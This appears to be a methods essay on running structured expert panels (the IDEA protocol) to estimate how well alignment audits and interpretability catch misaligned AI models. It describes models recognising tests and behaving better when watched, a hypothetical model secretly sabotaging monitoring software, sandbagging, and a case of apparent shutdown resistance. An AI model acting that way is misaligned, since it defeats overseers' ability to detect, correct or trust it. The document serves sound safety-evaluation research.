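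### Whether the tools can keep pace

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Nanda expects interpretability to lose the most ambitious version of this race because he sees no route to a deep and reliable understanding of models before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. In 2023, Segerie placed the field at level 2 of Hubinger's eight-level interpretability scale, on which only the top two levels offer some means of combating deception.

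A panel estimating how well an audit performs this year doesn't have to accept these forecasts, but it does have to ask whether its evidence comes from models as capable as the one under audit. In his September essay, Amodei thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If he is right, a result from a model released a year earlier may be a worse guide than it used to be. AI systems could also help improve auditing tools. Experts who think AI will speed up auditing and evasion about equally have little reason to raise or lower their estimate, but they should widen its uncertainty range.

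### Whether interpretability catches what behavioural tests miss

Adding interpretability audits to a risk model that already includes behavioural tests requires an estimate of how many more misaligned models auditors would catch by examining the models' internals. The interpretability tool's overall success rate isn't enough to calculate this. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of misaligned models and an interpretability tool catches 50%. If the tool is equally good at catching the models that behavioural tests miss, the two together catch 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. But if it mostly finds the same models, and catches only a tenth of those that behavioural tests miss, the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64%. If a model has a 0.10 chance of being misaligned, the chance that it is misaligned and both methods miss it is 0.020 in the first case and 0.036 in the second.

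Nanda has given an example in which the behavioural methods were enough. His team investigated a model that appeared to resist being shut down. They began with the simplest technique, reading its chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). The model seemed to think that a shutdown would stop it from completing the maths problems it had been given. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. The behaviour came from confusion rather than a dangerous disposition, and the team didn't need to examine the model's activations to find this out. An audit that flagged the model for resisting shutdown would have raised a false alarm.

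Chains of thought might not stay readable. Nanda calls their readability "very fragile", and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. In one study he helped with, models sometimes answered yes when asked whether one element had a larger atomic number than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. If developers' training methods made models' reasoning less readable, behavioural audits would become weaker and interpretability would add more.

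The best evidence that interpretability already adds something comes from models that recognise when they are being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it became more misaligned. A purely behavioural audit would have missed the difference. However, a similar intervention on Claude Mythos Preview had only modest effects. The best tools in *AuditBench* were also black-box, though it did not test for models recognising evaluations. Panellists will probably disagree most about how to weigh these results.

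Detecting more misaligned models can also mean more false alarms. Segerie asks what an auditor should conclude from a feature that resembles a gun, since the model may be dangerous or may only be able to recognise guns. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related objection to tools that translate activations into words: they can hallucinate the thoughts that auditors are trying to monitor, and auditors cannot trace which part of an activation led to the explanation. Experts who expect interpretability to catch more misaligned models should therefore also say how many aligned ones it would flag.

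### Why a survey answer is not a detection probability

Surveying hundreds of interpretability researchers would be cheaper than convening a panel, but the answers would be hard to use. Suppose a survey took its wording from Anthropic's 2027 goal and asked whether interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and 60% of respondents said yes. All the respondents could believe the detection probability is 0.55 and disagree only about whether that counts as "reliably", so the 60% would not be an estimate of that probability.

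The sentence also leaves out nearly everything that determines whether an audit succeeds, including what the fault is, what access and budget the auditors have, and what false-alarm rate they can tolerate. "Most model problems" could mean most kinds of problem or most instances, and a tool that found every harmless quirk but no concealed objective might satisfy either reading.

Surveys about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions are even less relevant to how well audits detect misalignment. A correct explanation of why a model refused a loan would not reveal a misaligned objective that played no part in that decision. And auditors might have a good test for one particular kind of deception even if the model explained its everyday decisions poorly.

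Surveys could help organisers check whether they have invited only people from one end of the range of opinion in the field. Respondents would need to know interpretability or auditing work, since a sample of all AI researchers would include many who have never used an interpretability tool or audited a model.

### Whom to invite

No single profession has all the knowledge the estimate requires. The table is a proposed list of the kinds of expert a panel would need, at a minimum.

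| Kind of expert | What they know from practice | Mistake to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | What the tools detect and how their readings mislead | Judging a tool by its best published cases |
| Behavioural auditors | How audits go under a deadline, and what reviewers overlook | Assuming that a misaligned model will misbehave when provoked |
| Builders of deliberately misaligned models | What makes a fault hard to find | Treating their own models as typical |
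| Sceptics of interpretability | Where simpler methods did as well or better | Answering a question about research priorities instead |
| Reliability specialists | How to estimate failure rates from few cases, and how inspectors perform | Treating a misaligned model like a passive defect |

Reliability specialists are the easiest panellists to overlook, because most of them know little about language models. But those who study how often inspectors find cracks in aircraft parts or reactor vessels have long experience with this kind of probability. They know that an instrument usually performs better in a laboratory than when an inspector uses it in the field. They are less used to defects that might conceal themselves, so they and the other panellists need each other's expertise.

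Two people of each kind would make a panel of ten, close to the nine who estimated the parameters of the AI cyber-risk model. The pool of candidates is small. Nanda estimated in 2025 that a couple of hundred people worked in mechanistic interpretability, and presumably only some of them had taken part in an audit.

Organisers should also check that the panel covers both sides of each of the four disputes. Labels such as "optimist" and "sceptic" are too crude for this. Nanda works on interpretability and values it, yet he shares much of Segerie's respect for simple behavioural methods. A seemingly balanced panel, with Nanda as its supporter and Segerie as its critic, might have nobody to argue that interpretability catches much that behavioural tests miss. Organisers could find such a gap before sending invitations by using a short questionnaire to ask each candidate where they stand on each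 dispute and why.

### Employers, shares and grants

Many of the best-informed candidates work for companies that benefit if people trust their audits. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, and that it was investing in interpretability start-ups. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has since filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. An employee who holds shares would have a personal stake in whether investors believe the company can detect dangerous models.

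The bias can also be downwards. A researcher who depends on grants benefits most when the tools look promising but unfinished, which discourages both very low and very high estimates. Sceptics have interests too. Segerie, for example, co-founded an organisation that pursues the kind of safety work he had recommended over interpretability. Statements against the speaker's interest are easier to trust, such as the head of an interpretability team saying that too many people work on interpretability. But even these show only that the speaker is candid, not that the speaker estimates probabilities accurately.

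Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would remove most of the people who have audited a frontier model, along with what they know about unpublished failures. It makes more sense for all panellists to declare their employers, shareholdings, grants and any auditing tools they helped build, and for the declarations to be published with the results. The organisers can also limit how many panellists come from any one company, then recalculate the result without each company's staff in turn. This would reveal a bias shared by colleagues that leaving out one person at a time could miss.

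Embedded evaluators might offer inside knowledge with fewer conflicts of interest. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators, such as METR, have ongoing access to AI companies much like that of employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 2026, he reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. They would see how audits are done and where they fail, without necessarily holding shares in the company. But they depend on the company for continued access, and a confidentiality agreement might stop them from explaining their estimates to the rest of the panel.

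### Experts who share sources

Agreement among ten experts is less convincing if they all read the same three papers. In this field they probably did, and Anthropic probably ran or took part in many of the experiments they read about. Outsiders also rely heavily on the companies' own documents. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An academic with no financial tie to Anthropic may still base an estimate on evidence that Anthropic selected.

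Even experts who disagree about interpretability can be closely connected. Segerie's critique began as a response to a list of interpretability's possible benefits that Nanda compiled, and he thanked Nanda for feedback. Such exchanges improve arguments, but they may also lead both sides to overlook the same thing.

Nanda describes how a whole field can misread a result. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. Later work suggested that such edits could add a new association strong enough to override the old one, whereas the tempting first interpretation was that they replaced the stored fact. After a mention of the Eiffel Tower, an edited model might even say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Everyone who had relied on the first interpretation to judge how well researchers could alter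 a model's knowledge would have been wrong in the same direction.

Suppose that *n* experts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. By a standard formula, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and twenty to 1.9. With a correlation of 0.2, ten are equivalent to 3.6. Adding one expert who draws on different sources can therefore improve the estimate more than doubling the number who know the same experiments, provided the new expert knows enough about the subject.

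Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors would be on a panel about alignment audits, but organisers can get some idea by asking each expert, before any discussion, which results most influenced their estimate. If seven of ten name *AuditBench*, a flaw in that benchmark would shift all seven estimates together, and close agreement among them would be weak evidence that they are right.

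## Wording a question that experts can answer

If each expert has a different audit in mind, the average of their answers is meaningless, even when the panel is well chosen. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) therefore want every expert to understand a question in the same way. They also count an elicitation as structured only if its questions are hypothetically verifiable.

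### One answer in principle

Decision analysts test a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future ones, but has no judgment. The question is ready for experts if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University applies this test even though he treats probability as a person's degree of belief, because a belief still has to be about something definite. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson et al., 2018) similarly requires that someone could determine the true answer, at least in principle. A question about how often audits detect misalignment can meet that standard even though nobody is going to collect a hundred naturally misaligned models and audit them all.

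*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) turns the same idea into a checklist that an AI agent uses to vet forecasting questions. The agent checks whether ten people who looked at the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome, whether every cutoff distinguishes "at least 50%" from "more than 50%", and whether a technicality could produce an answer contrary to the question's spirit.

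The question "Would interpretability catch a deceptive model?" fails all of these tests. The clairvoyant would have to ask which model, what it is deceptive about, who is looking for the deception, and what counts as catching it.

### Repairing the question

"Deceptive" could describe a model that flatters its users, underperforms on tests or conceals an objective. If the risk model is about AI systems that sabotage the software used to monitor them, "a model that sabotages monitoring software" is more specific, but even a clairvoyant would have to judge intent to tell sabotage from honest error. To avoid this, the question can describe a model that leaves an exploitable weakness in 1% of the monitoring software it writes, but in only 0.1% of comparable software for other purposes. The question should also state that nobody trained the model to do this, because experts disagree about whether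 results on implanted faults carry over to natural ones.

The question also needs to specify how capable the model is. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) described hypothetical models to cybersecurity experts by naming the hardest benchmark task each model could solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts inferred each model's broader abilities from that task. An audit question can instead name a real model that panellists can look up, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

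The question should also give a number for the model's awareness of audits. Suppose the model recognises 90% of test scenarios as tests, and in those it leaves weaknesses at only the ordinary rate of 0.1%. Experts can then work out what a purely behavioural audit would find. In 2,000 scenarios that ask for monitoring software, the model would take 200 to be real and sabotage about 2 of them. It would make about 2 ordinary errors in the other 1,800. The auditors would see about 4 weaknesses, compared with 2 from a sound model, and a sound model would produce 4 or more about one time in seven. An expert told only that the model "may be aware of testing" could not tell how weak the behavioural evidence is.

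The question should describe the auditors in as much detail as the model. Taylor and colleagues initially gave their blue team 160 person-hours, which is a reasonable budget to copy. The question should also state whether the auditors can see the training data, since that access determined the outcome of Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, and whether they can retrain the model, since retraining helped Taylor's team. Finally, it should state what the auditors have been told, because auditors who know that something is wrong will search differently from those doing a routine check.

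A flag could be a suspicion, a credence above some threshold, or a decision. A decision is easiest to verify, so the sample question below counts a written recommendation to delay release as a flag. Unlike in *AuditBench*, the recommendation counts even if the auditors suspect the wrong fault, because the delay would still keep the model out of use.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* also calls for a fixed time and defined units. The date matters because auditing tools improve quickly. Hanea and colleagues recommend using relative frequencies as the units wherever they make sense. An audit will either flag a single model or not, so it is unclear what an expert would mean by a 60% chance with a range of 40% to 75%. If experts instead estimate the share of many models that would be flagged, the range describes where that share might lie. They should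 estimate the long-run share, so that their ranges don't have to cover chance variation between batches. If the long-run share were 60%, a batch of 100 models could easily yield 55 or 65 flags.

With these repairs, the question might read as follows. The details are illustrative, and organisers would choose them to match their own risk model.

> Imagine a very large number of AI models, each about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 on the attached list of benchmarks. When one of these models takes a task to be real, it leaves an exploitable weakness in 1% of the software it writes for monitoring AI systems and in 0.1% of all other software it writes. Nobody trained it to do this. It recognises 90% of test scenarios as tests, and in those its rate is 0.1% for all software. Before each model's release, four auditors spend a total of 160 working hours on a routine investigation, starting on 1 February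 2027. Each has worked on at least two earlier audits. They can run the model, read its weights and activations, and retrain copies of it, but they cannot see its training data. They may use any auditing tool or AI system that is publicly available on the starting date. They have no particular reason to suspect the model. Out of every 100 such models, for how many would the auditors' written report recommend delaying release because of suspected misalignment of any kind?

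Experts would give a best guess and a range, in a format that the IDEA protocol specifies. Before they see the question, someone should test it for ambiguity. Hanea and colleagues put a specialist on the organising team who helps word the questions but does not answer them. That specialist could write ten imaginary audit reports, some of them evasive, and ask colleagues which ones recommend delay. If the colleagues disagree, the definition of a flag needs more work.

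The answer to a question this detailed covers only one kind of misaligned model. If the risk model also includes models that sandbag or models that cannot recognise tests, it needs further questions and an estimate of how common each kind is. The number of questions experts can answer is limited. Hanea and colleagues pass on a suggestion of about 20 in a day, though they know of no study that measured how experts' performance changes with the number.

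### The whole audit, interpretability alone, and the gain

The sample question is about the detection probability of the whole audit, in which auditors can use both behavioural tests and interpretability. Restricting the same auditors to the model's weights and activations would give the detection probability of interpretability alone. The gain from interpretability is the whole audit's detection probability minus that of an audit without interpretability. This gain can be small even when interpretability alone has a high detection probability.

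The table shows an invented case with 100 misaligned models.

| | Interpretability flags | Interpretability misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests flag | 78 | 6 | 84 |
| Behavioural tests miss | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the auditors flag a model whenever either method does, adding interpretability to the behavioural tests raises the probability of detection only from 0.84 to 0.86, even though it is 0.80 for interpretability alone.

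Adding interpretability can make an audit worse. Time spent on activations leaves less for reading transcripts, and in *AuditBench* some interpretability tools led the agent to follow false leads. The question should therefore compare two audits with the same total budget, one with interpretability and one without, and allow experts to answer that interpretability makes the audit worse.

The organisers should also ask directly how many more models the audit would flag with interpretability, because they can't recover this gain from two separate ranges. Suppose an expert thinks the audit would flag 70 to 92 of the 100 models without interpretability and 72 to 94 with it. Subtracting the extremes gives a gain of anywhere from −20 to 24. The same expert might be confident that the gain is between 0 and 5, since whatever makes the models hard to catch would lower both figures. Bojke, Soares and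 colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, recommend that an elicitation capture this kind of correlation, for example by asking for one quantity conditional on the other. The organisers could ask, "If the audit without interpretability flagged 84 of the 100, how many would the full audit flag?"

### Asking about false alarms

An expert who answers 90 to the sample question may be imagining very skilful auditors or auditors who flag models too readily. The organisers therefore also have to ask how many of 100 aligned models the same auditors would flag, with the same budget, tools and definition of a flag.

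The question needs to define "sound" as carefully as "misaligned". Experts who picture sound models as having no odd habits will probably give too low a false-alarm rate, because harmless habits triggered the probes in Taylor and colleagues' game. A better question would describe sound models as ones that leave weaknesses at the ordinary rate in all software, have no concealed objective, and show the usual quirks of a newly trained model. The organisers would need to list those quirks, because the sample question counts a flag for any kind of misalignment.

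Health researchers have sometimes avoided asking experts for such rates. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes converting a test's sensitivity and specificity (the medical counterparts of the detection probability and one minus the false-alarm rate) into the probability that a patient has the disease, given the test result. This helps when experts find sensitivity and specificity hard to judge.

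Asking experts how likely a flagged model is to be misaligned would work badly for audits. Nobody has a record of flagged models whose true condition later became known, and the answer would also depend on how common the expert thinks misalignment is. For example, two experts might agree that an audit flags 60% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones. If one thinks 1% of models are misaligned and the other thinks 20% are, the first should expect about 6% of flagged models to be misaligned and the second should expect 60%, even though they agree about how well the audit works.

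### Asking about the whole or its parts

The sample question asks for the result directly. The organisers could instead break the audit into stages and ask how often it uncovers relevant evidence, how often the auditors interpret that evidence correctly, and how often they then recommend delay. Benford and colleagues allow both approaches. Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of elicitation guidelines, all of which favour breaking a quantity into smaller ones that are easier to observe, but they found little empirical evidence for most of the choices such guidelines discuss.

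Suppose evidence surfaces for 50 of 100 misaligned models, the auditors interpret it correctly for 40 of those 50, and they recommend delay for 36 of those 40. The detection probability through this route is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. These probabilities can be multiplied because each one after the first is conditional on success at the previous stage.

The result will be wrong if the experts estimate the stages as though they were independent. Suppose 50 of the 100 models have conspicuous faults and 50 have faint ones. Evidence surfaces for 40 of the conspicuous faults, and the auditors interpret 38 of them correctly. It surfaces for only 10 of the faint faults, and they interpret 2 correctly. That makes 40 correct interpretations out of 50, as before. But if the organisers ask how often auditors would interpret the evidence correctly when given it for all 100 models, the answer is the average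 of 95% and 20%, or 57.5%, and the product becomes 0.5 × 0.575 × 0.9 = 0.26.

In this example, the mistake understates detection by ten percentage points, because evidence that surfaces easily is also easy to interpret. It would overstate detection for a tool that mostly surfaced ambiguous material. Wording each question conditionally fixes both errors, as in "Among the models for which the evidence has surfaced, how many would the auditors interpret correctly?" Murray and colleagues make their cyberattack probabilities conditional on earlier steps, although they leave out other dependencies, such as the likelihood that more attackers would try an attack that usually succeeds.

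Murray and colleagues find that small questions are easier to answer and that they show which step matters most. For audits, small questions could separate a failure to surface evidence from what *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. To test whether an expert could spot bad estimates of individual steps, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer.

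Splitting a question also loses information. Murray and colleagues warn that explicit steps inevitably omit some of the ways things can happen, which an expert judging the whole might have considered. The three stages above leave out auditors who recommend delay for the wrong reason, although the sample question counts them. If that happened for 5% of the 64 models that the stages miss, total detection would be about 0.39 instead of 0.36. Experts answering narrow questions may also each picture a different mechanism, so their combined answers may not describe any possible audit.

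Murray and colleagues' rules include not splitting a step further when data exist on its outcome but not on the process that produces it. For audits, this slightly favours the direct question, because most games with human auditors report verdicts and few measure each stage. *AuditBench* is the main exception.

### Disagreement that narrow questions can hide

Murray and most of his colleagues work for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. SaferAI asked experts how likely a given attacker was to succeed with a given technique against a given target, using an AI model of a given ability. It then combined the answers into a figure for annual damage. When SaferAI presented the method in an online post in 2026, a commenter doubted that such narrow questions were worthwhile. The commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if asked about the damage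 directly, because they would allow for effects that the risk model left out. For example, a profitable attack would attract many more attackers, while defenders who were losing money would improve their defences.

SaferAI's team replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and much easier to agree on. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Asking the experts only about the parts then hides that uncertainty inside a model that the organisers chose and most of the experts might reject.

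The team answered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different scenarios. Narrow questions get everyone to consider the same one, so any remaining disagreement is about the estimate. The team conceded that letting experts imagine their own scenarios might be useful, since the average would then cover a wider range of assumptions. They said they had no good counterargument and had not tested the idea. They also admitted that combining the narrow answers might lose whatever accuracy the questions gained. They hoped eventually to use both methods and check the detailed model against the direct estimates, but had not yet had the time or the money to pay experts.

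The commenter's objection is stronger for audits, because cyberattacks have well-documented steps, whereas nobody has established that surfacing, interpreting and acting are the right stages for an audit. SaferAI told the commenter that it was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss-of-control risks. SaferAI's reply to the objection is also weaker for the sample question, which already describes the scenario in detail. If two experts answer 36 and 55, they are unlikely to be picturing entirely different audits.

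Suppose those two experts accept the same figures for the three stages. The one who answered 55 may think that auditors often become suspicious without finding any specific evidence, a route that the stages omit. Publishing only the product, 0.36, would hide this. Organisers can reveal it by asking the direct question before showing anyone the stages, then asking for the stage probabilities, and finally asking each expert to explain any gap between the product and their direct answer. An expert may then correct a careless estimate or name a route that the organisers missed. If the gap remains, the organisers should report both figures and not treat agreement on the stages as agreement on the detection probability.

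## The IDEA protocol, step by step

Once organisers have a question that experts can answer, they can use the IDEA protocol to collect the answers without letting the most confident person decide them. The name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity, the control of invasive pests and diseases. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives detailed instructions for running it. Although the name puts "Estimate" after "Discuss", experts estimate both before and after the discussion.

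### Two private estimates with a discussion between them

Hemming and colleagues recommend starting with a meeting, by teleconference if necessary, at which the organisers explain why they need numbers and go through the questions. The organisers also ask the experts not to discuss the questions with each other yet, although the experts may consult anyone else and any source. The experts then have about two weeks to investigate. For each question they submit a best guess, a range and their reasons, and they do not see each other's answers until everyone has finished.

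Organisers have to decide what evidence to send with the questions. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background information until the discussion, because experts tend to anchor on any figure they see. Murray and colleagues gave their cybersecurity experts as much context as they could, including base rates and incident reports. For audits, withholding the figures looks better. A panellist who has just read that the agent in *AuditBench* succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone may give an estimate close to that figure, although the benchmark's models, auditors and definition of success all differ from those in the sample question. Experts who already know the result will still use it, and the organisers can send it to everyone else before the second estimate.

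After the experts submit their first answers, an analyst checks for mistakes, such as a lowest value entered in the best-guess box, and asks whoever made them what they meant. Each expert then receives a graph of all the answers, labelled with codenames, along with the group average and everyone's comments.

A facilitator guides the discussion, which can take place by email, by teleconference or in a workshop. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. Suppose one panellist answered 85 to the sample question and another answered 30. The facilitator might ask the whole group what would lead auditors to flag only 30 of the 100 models. The panellist who answered 30 might explain that the models sabotage almost nothing in scenarios they recognise as tests. The one who answered 85 might have been counting on a search of the training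 data, which the question rules out. Both then give new estimates, again privately. The panellist who answered 85 might come down to 60 while the other stays at 30.

The discussion is there to expose different readings of the question, share evidence and make experts consider how they might be wrong. Nobody asks them to agree. Pressure to agree would undermine the discussion, because people might defer to a senior colleague or keep their objections to themselves, and the agreed number would suggest more certainty than anybody had. A risk model also needs to include the disagreement. If informed people still answer 60 and 30 after hearing each other's reasons, a single agreed figure of 45 would misrepresent what the field knows.

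To combine the second estimates, the analyst usually averages the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits separately. This is easy to explain but can produce a range that no expert considers likely. For example, if one expert's range is 0.1 to 0.3 and another's is 0.7 to 0.9, the averaged range is 0.4 to 0.6. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that, in two large studies of past elicitations, this kind of averaging did worse than fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions. They keep it for its simplicity until researchers have tested the alternatives within IDEA. They also want organisers to publish each expert's second estimate next to the average, so that readers can see how far the panel disagreed.

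### The four-step question

In IDEA, experts usually give four numbers for each quantity, in a fixed order. For the sample question, the wording might be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of models, out of 100, for which the auditors would recommend delay?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

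Experts give the extremes first so that they consider the evidence for low and high values before they can anchor on a best guess. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage limits of 0 and 100, which are safe but uninformative. A confidence below 50% would mean that the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, and in Hemming and colleagues' experience experts rarely believe that.

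Many elicitations fix the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, which found that experts were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence level and the analyst then rescaled the range. One plausible explanation is that people find it hard to fit a range to a given confidence level. An expert might write "40 to 80" whether asked for a 70% range or a 90% one, but can still admit afterwards to being only 70% sure. Very wide ranges would also reduce overconfidence without making the estimates better, so organisers should check how wide the ranges are as well as how often they contain the truth.

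The format suits the sample question because the answer is a share of many models. For a one-off event, such as whether auditors will flag one particular model, Hemming and colleagues drop the last question. In their 2021 review, Hanea and colleagues recommend putting only the best guess for such an event into the risk model and using the limits just to help experts think. They find the idea that thinking about limits improves the best guess sensible, but say it hasn't been tested enough.

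IDEA's instructions do not define whether a best guess is a mean, a median or the single most likely value. The difference matters when an expert's beliefs are lopsided, as they often are near 0 and 1. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the most likely value, which experts find easier to give. Suppose that an expert's beliefs follow a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 9.5 and 2.5. The curve peaks at 0.85, but its mean is 0.79 because it stretches further below the peak than above it. Using 0.85 in a risk model would imply that the audit misses 15% of misaligned models, whereas the expert's beliefs imply an average of 21%. Organisers should therefore tell experts which value to give.

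### Rescaling ranges to a common confidence level

Before anyone can compare the ranges, the analyst has to convert them to the same confidence level. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the level the analyst wants, Hemming and colleagues use:

- new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*
- new upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

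Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 0.60 and a range of 0.40 to 0.80, with 70% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 0.90/0.70, or about 1.29. Each distance grows from 0.20 to about 0.26, so the range becomes roughly 0.34 to 0.86.

The formula fails when the best guess is close to 0 or 1. If the best guess is 0.85 and the upper limit is 0.98, with 60% confidence, the distance of 0.13 grows by half to 0.195 and the new upper limit is 1.045, which is impossible because an audit can't detect more than 100% of misaligned models. Hemming and colleagues cut such values off at 1. That is harmless on a graph, but in a risk model an upper limit of 1 would mean that the audit might catch every misaligned model, although the expert's upper limit was 0.98.

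The analyst can avoid this by stretching the range on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It has no upper or lower bound, and any value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The log-odds of 0.85 is 1.73, and the log-odds of 0.98 is 3.89, which is 2.16 higher. Multiplying this difference by 1.5 gives 3.24. Adding that to 1.73 puts the new limit at 4.97, which converts back to a probability of about 0.993.

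The table compares the two methods on three invented answers.

| Lowest, best, highest | Confidence | 90% range by the formula | 90% range on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 70% | 0.34 to 0.86 | 0.35 to 0.84 |
| 0.60, 0.85, 0.98 | 60% | 0.475 to 1.045 | 0.44 to 0.993 |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.15 | 60% | −0.01 to 0.20 | 0.004 to 0.24 |

The methods nearly agree in the middle of the scale. The last row could be a false-alarm rate, and the formula is more likely to fail at the lower end for such a rate.

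Even with log-odds, we still have to choose how far to stretch the range. Multiplying by *S*/*C* assumes that a range widens in proportion to its confidence level. If the expert's beliefs followed a bell curve, going from 60% to 90% would multiply the distance by 1.95 instead of 1.5. On the log-odds scale, that would move the upper limit in the second row from 0.993 to 0.997. At that limit, the share of misaligned models the audit misses would fall by more than half, from about 0.7% to 0.3%.

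Hemming and colleagues found that fitting curves instead of using their formula makes little difference to the graphs or the discussions that follow, which are the main purpose of the rescaled ranges. Organisers who put the limits into a risk model need to be more careful. The experts can help, because they see their rescaled ranges before the second round and can change any that do not match their beliefs. For example, an expert who said 0.98 may well object to a rescaled value of 0.993.

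The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so an expert who gives 100 out of 100 as a limit should be asked a follow-up question. Experts should also be allowed to use decimals, because the highest whole number short of certainty is 99.

### How much the second estimate improves

Researchers first tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Participants predicted geopolitical events, discussed their reasoning and predicted again. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that IDEA performed well against a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes.

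A later test used the four-step question to elicit quantities, so it is closer to what an audit panel would do. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people to estimate 14 quantities that monitoring programmes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef would soon measure, such as air temperature and starfish density. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and the researchers assigned them at random to eight groups. Fifty-eight stayed for the second round, leaving five to nine in each group. The researchers later obtained true values for 13 of the questions.

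They rescaled all ranges to 80%, so about 80% of the true values should have fallen inside. For the median group, the share rose from 69% in the first round to 77% in the second, or about one more question out of 13. The median width of the groups' ranges stayed the same, so the groups did not achieve this just by widening their ranges. The median error of their best guesses fell from 0.031 to 0.027, on a scale where 0 is perfect and about 0.3 is the worst possible. Six groups became more accurate and two became less accurate.

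Participants typically revised 3 of their 13 best guesses and 7 of their ranges. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall, and about two-thirds of a typical person's changes were improvements. For the group averages, only 52% of changes were improvements, hardly better than chance. The second round helped modestly. The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so Hemming and colleagues can't rule out that simply reconsidering the questions produced the gains.

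Some of the largest improvements came from correcting misunderstandings and slips. In an example from the practical guide, all but one of a group's experts estimated a density of 0.5 or fewer starfish per two-minute survey, but the outlier raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Errors on an audit question can't be as extreme because answers can't exceed 100, but a panellist who reported the number of models missed instead of the number flagged would answer 10 instead of 90.

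In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their colleagues had recommended. The one clear difference was that women's first-round ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, though women's ranges were somewhat wider. Averaging all 58 participants' estimates worked no better than a typical group of five to nine. These results support recruiting a varied panel of about ten rather than searching for one outstanding auditor.

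Many of the quantities the reef experts estimated came from long-running monitoring programmes, an advantage an audit panel would lack. Discussion can spread what some members of a group know, but it can't replace measurements that nobody has taken.

Researchers have also used IDEA for very different tasks. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* uses it to predict whether social-science findings would replicate, and *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* uses it to score new issues involving AI and human enhancement. The issue scores can't be checked against true values, so they add no evidence that IDEA makes estimates more accurate.

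### Delphi and SHELF

IDEA keeps Delphi's private answers and feedback, but adds an open discussion and stops after the second estimate, whether or not the experts agree. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process makes answers more accurate. But discussion can also make the experts' errors more correlated. Hanea and colleagues say that some researchers think the benefits outweigh this drawback, but that there is little evidence either way. Organisers who keep both rounds of estimates can at least see how much the estimates converged after the discussion.

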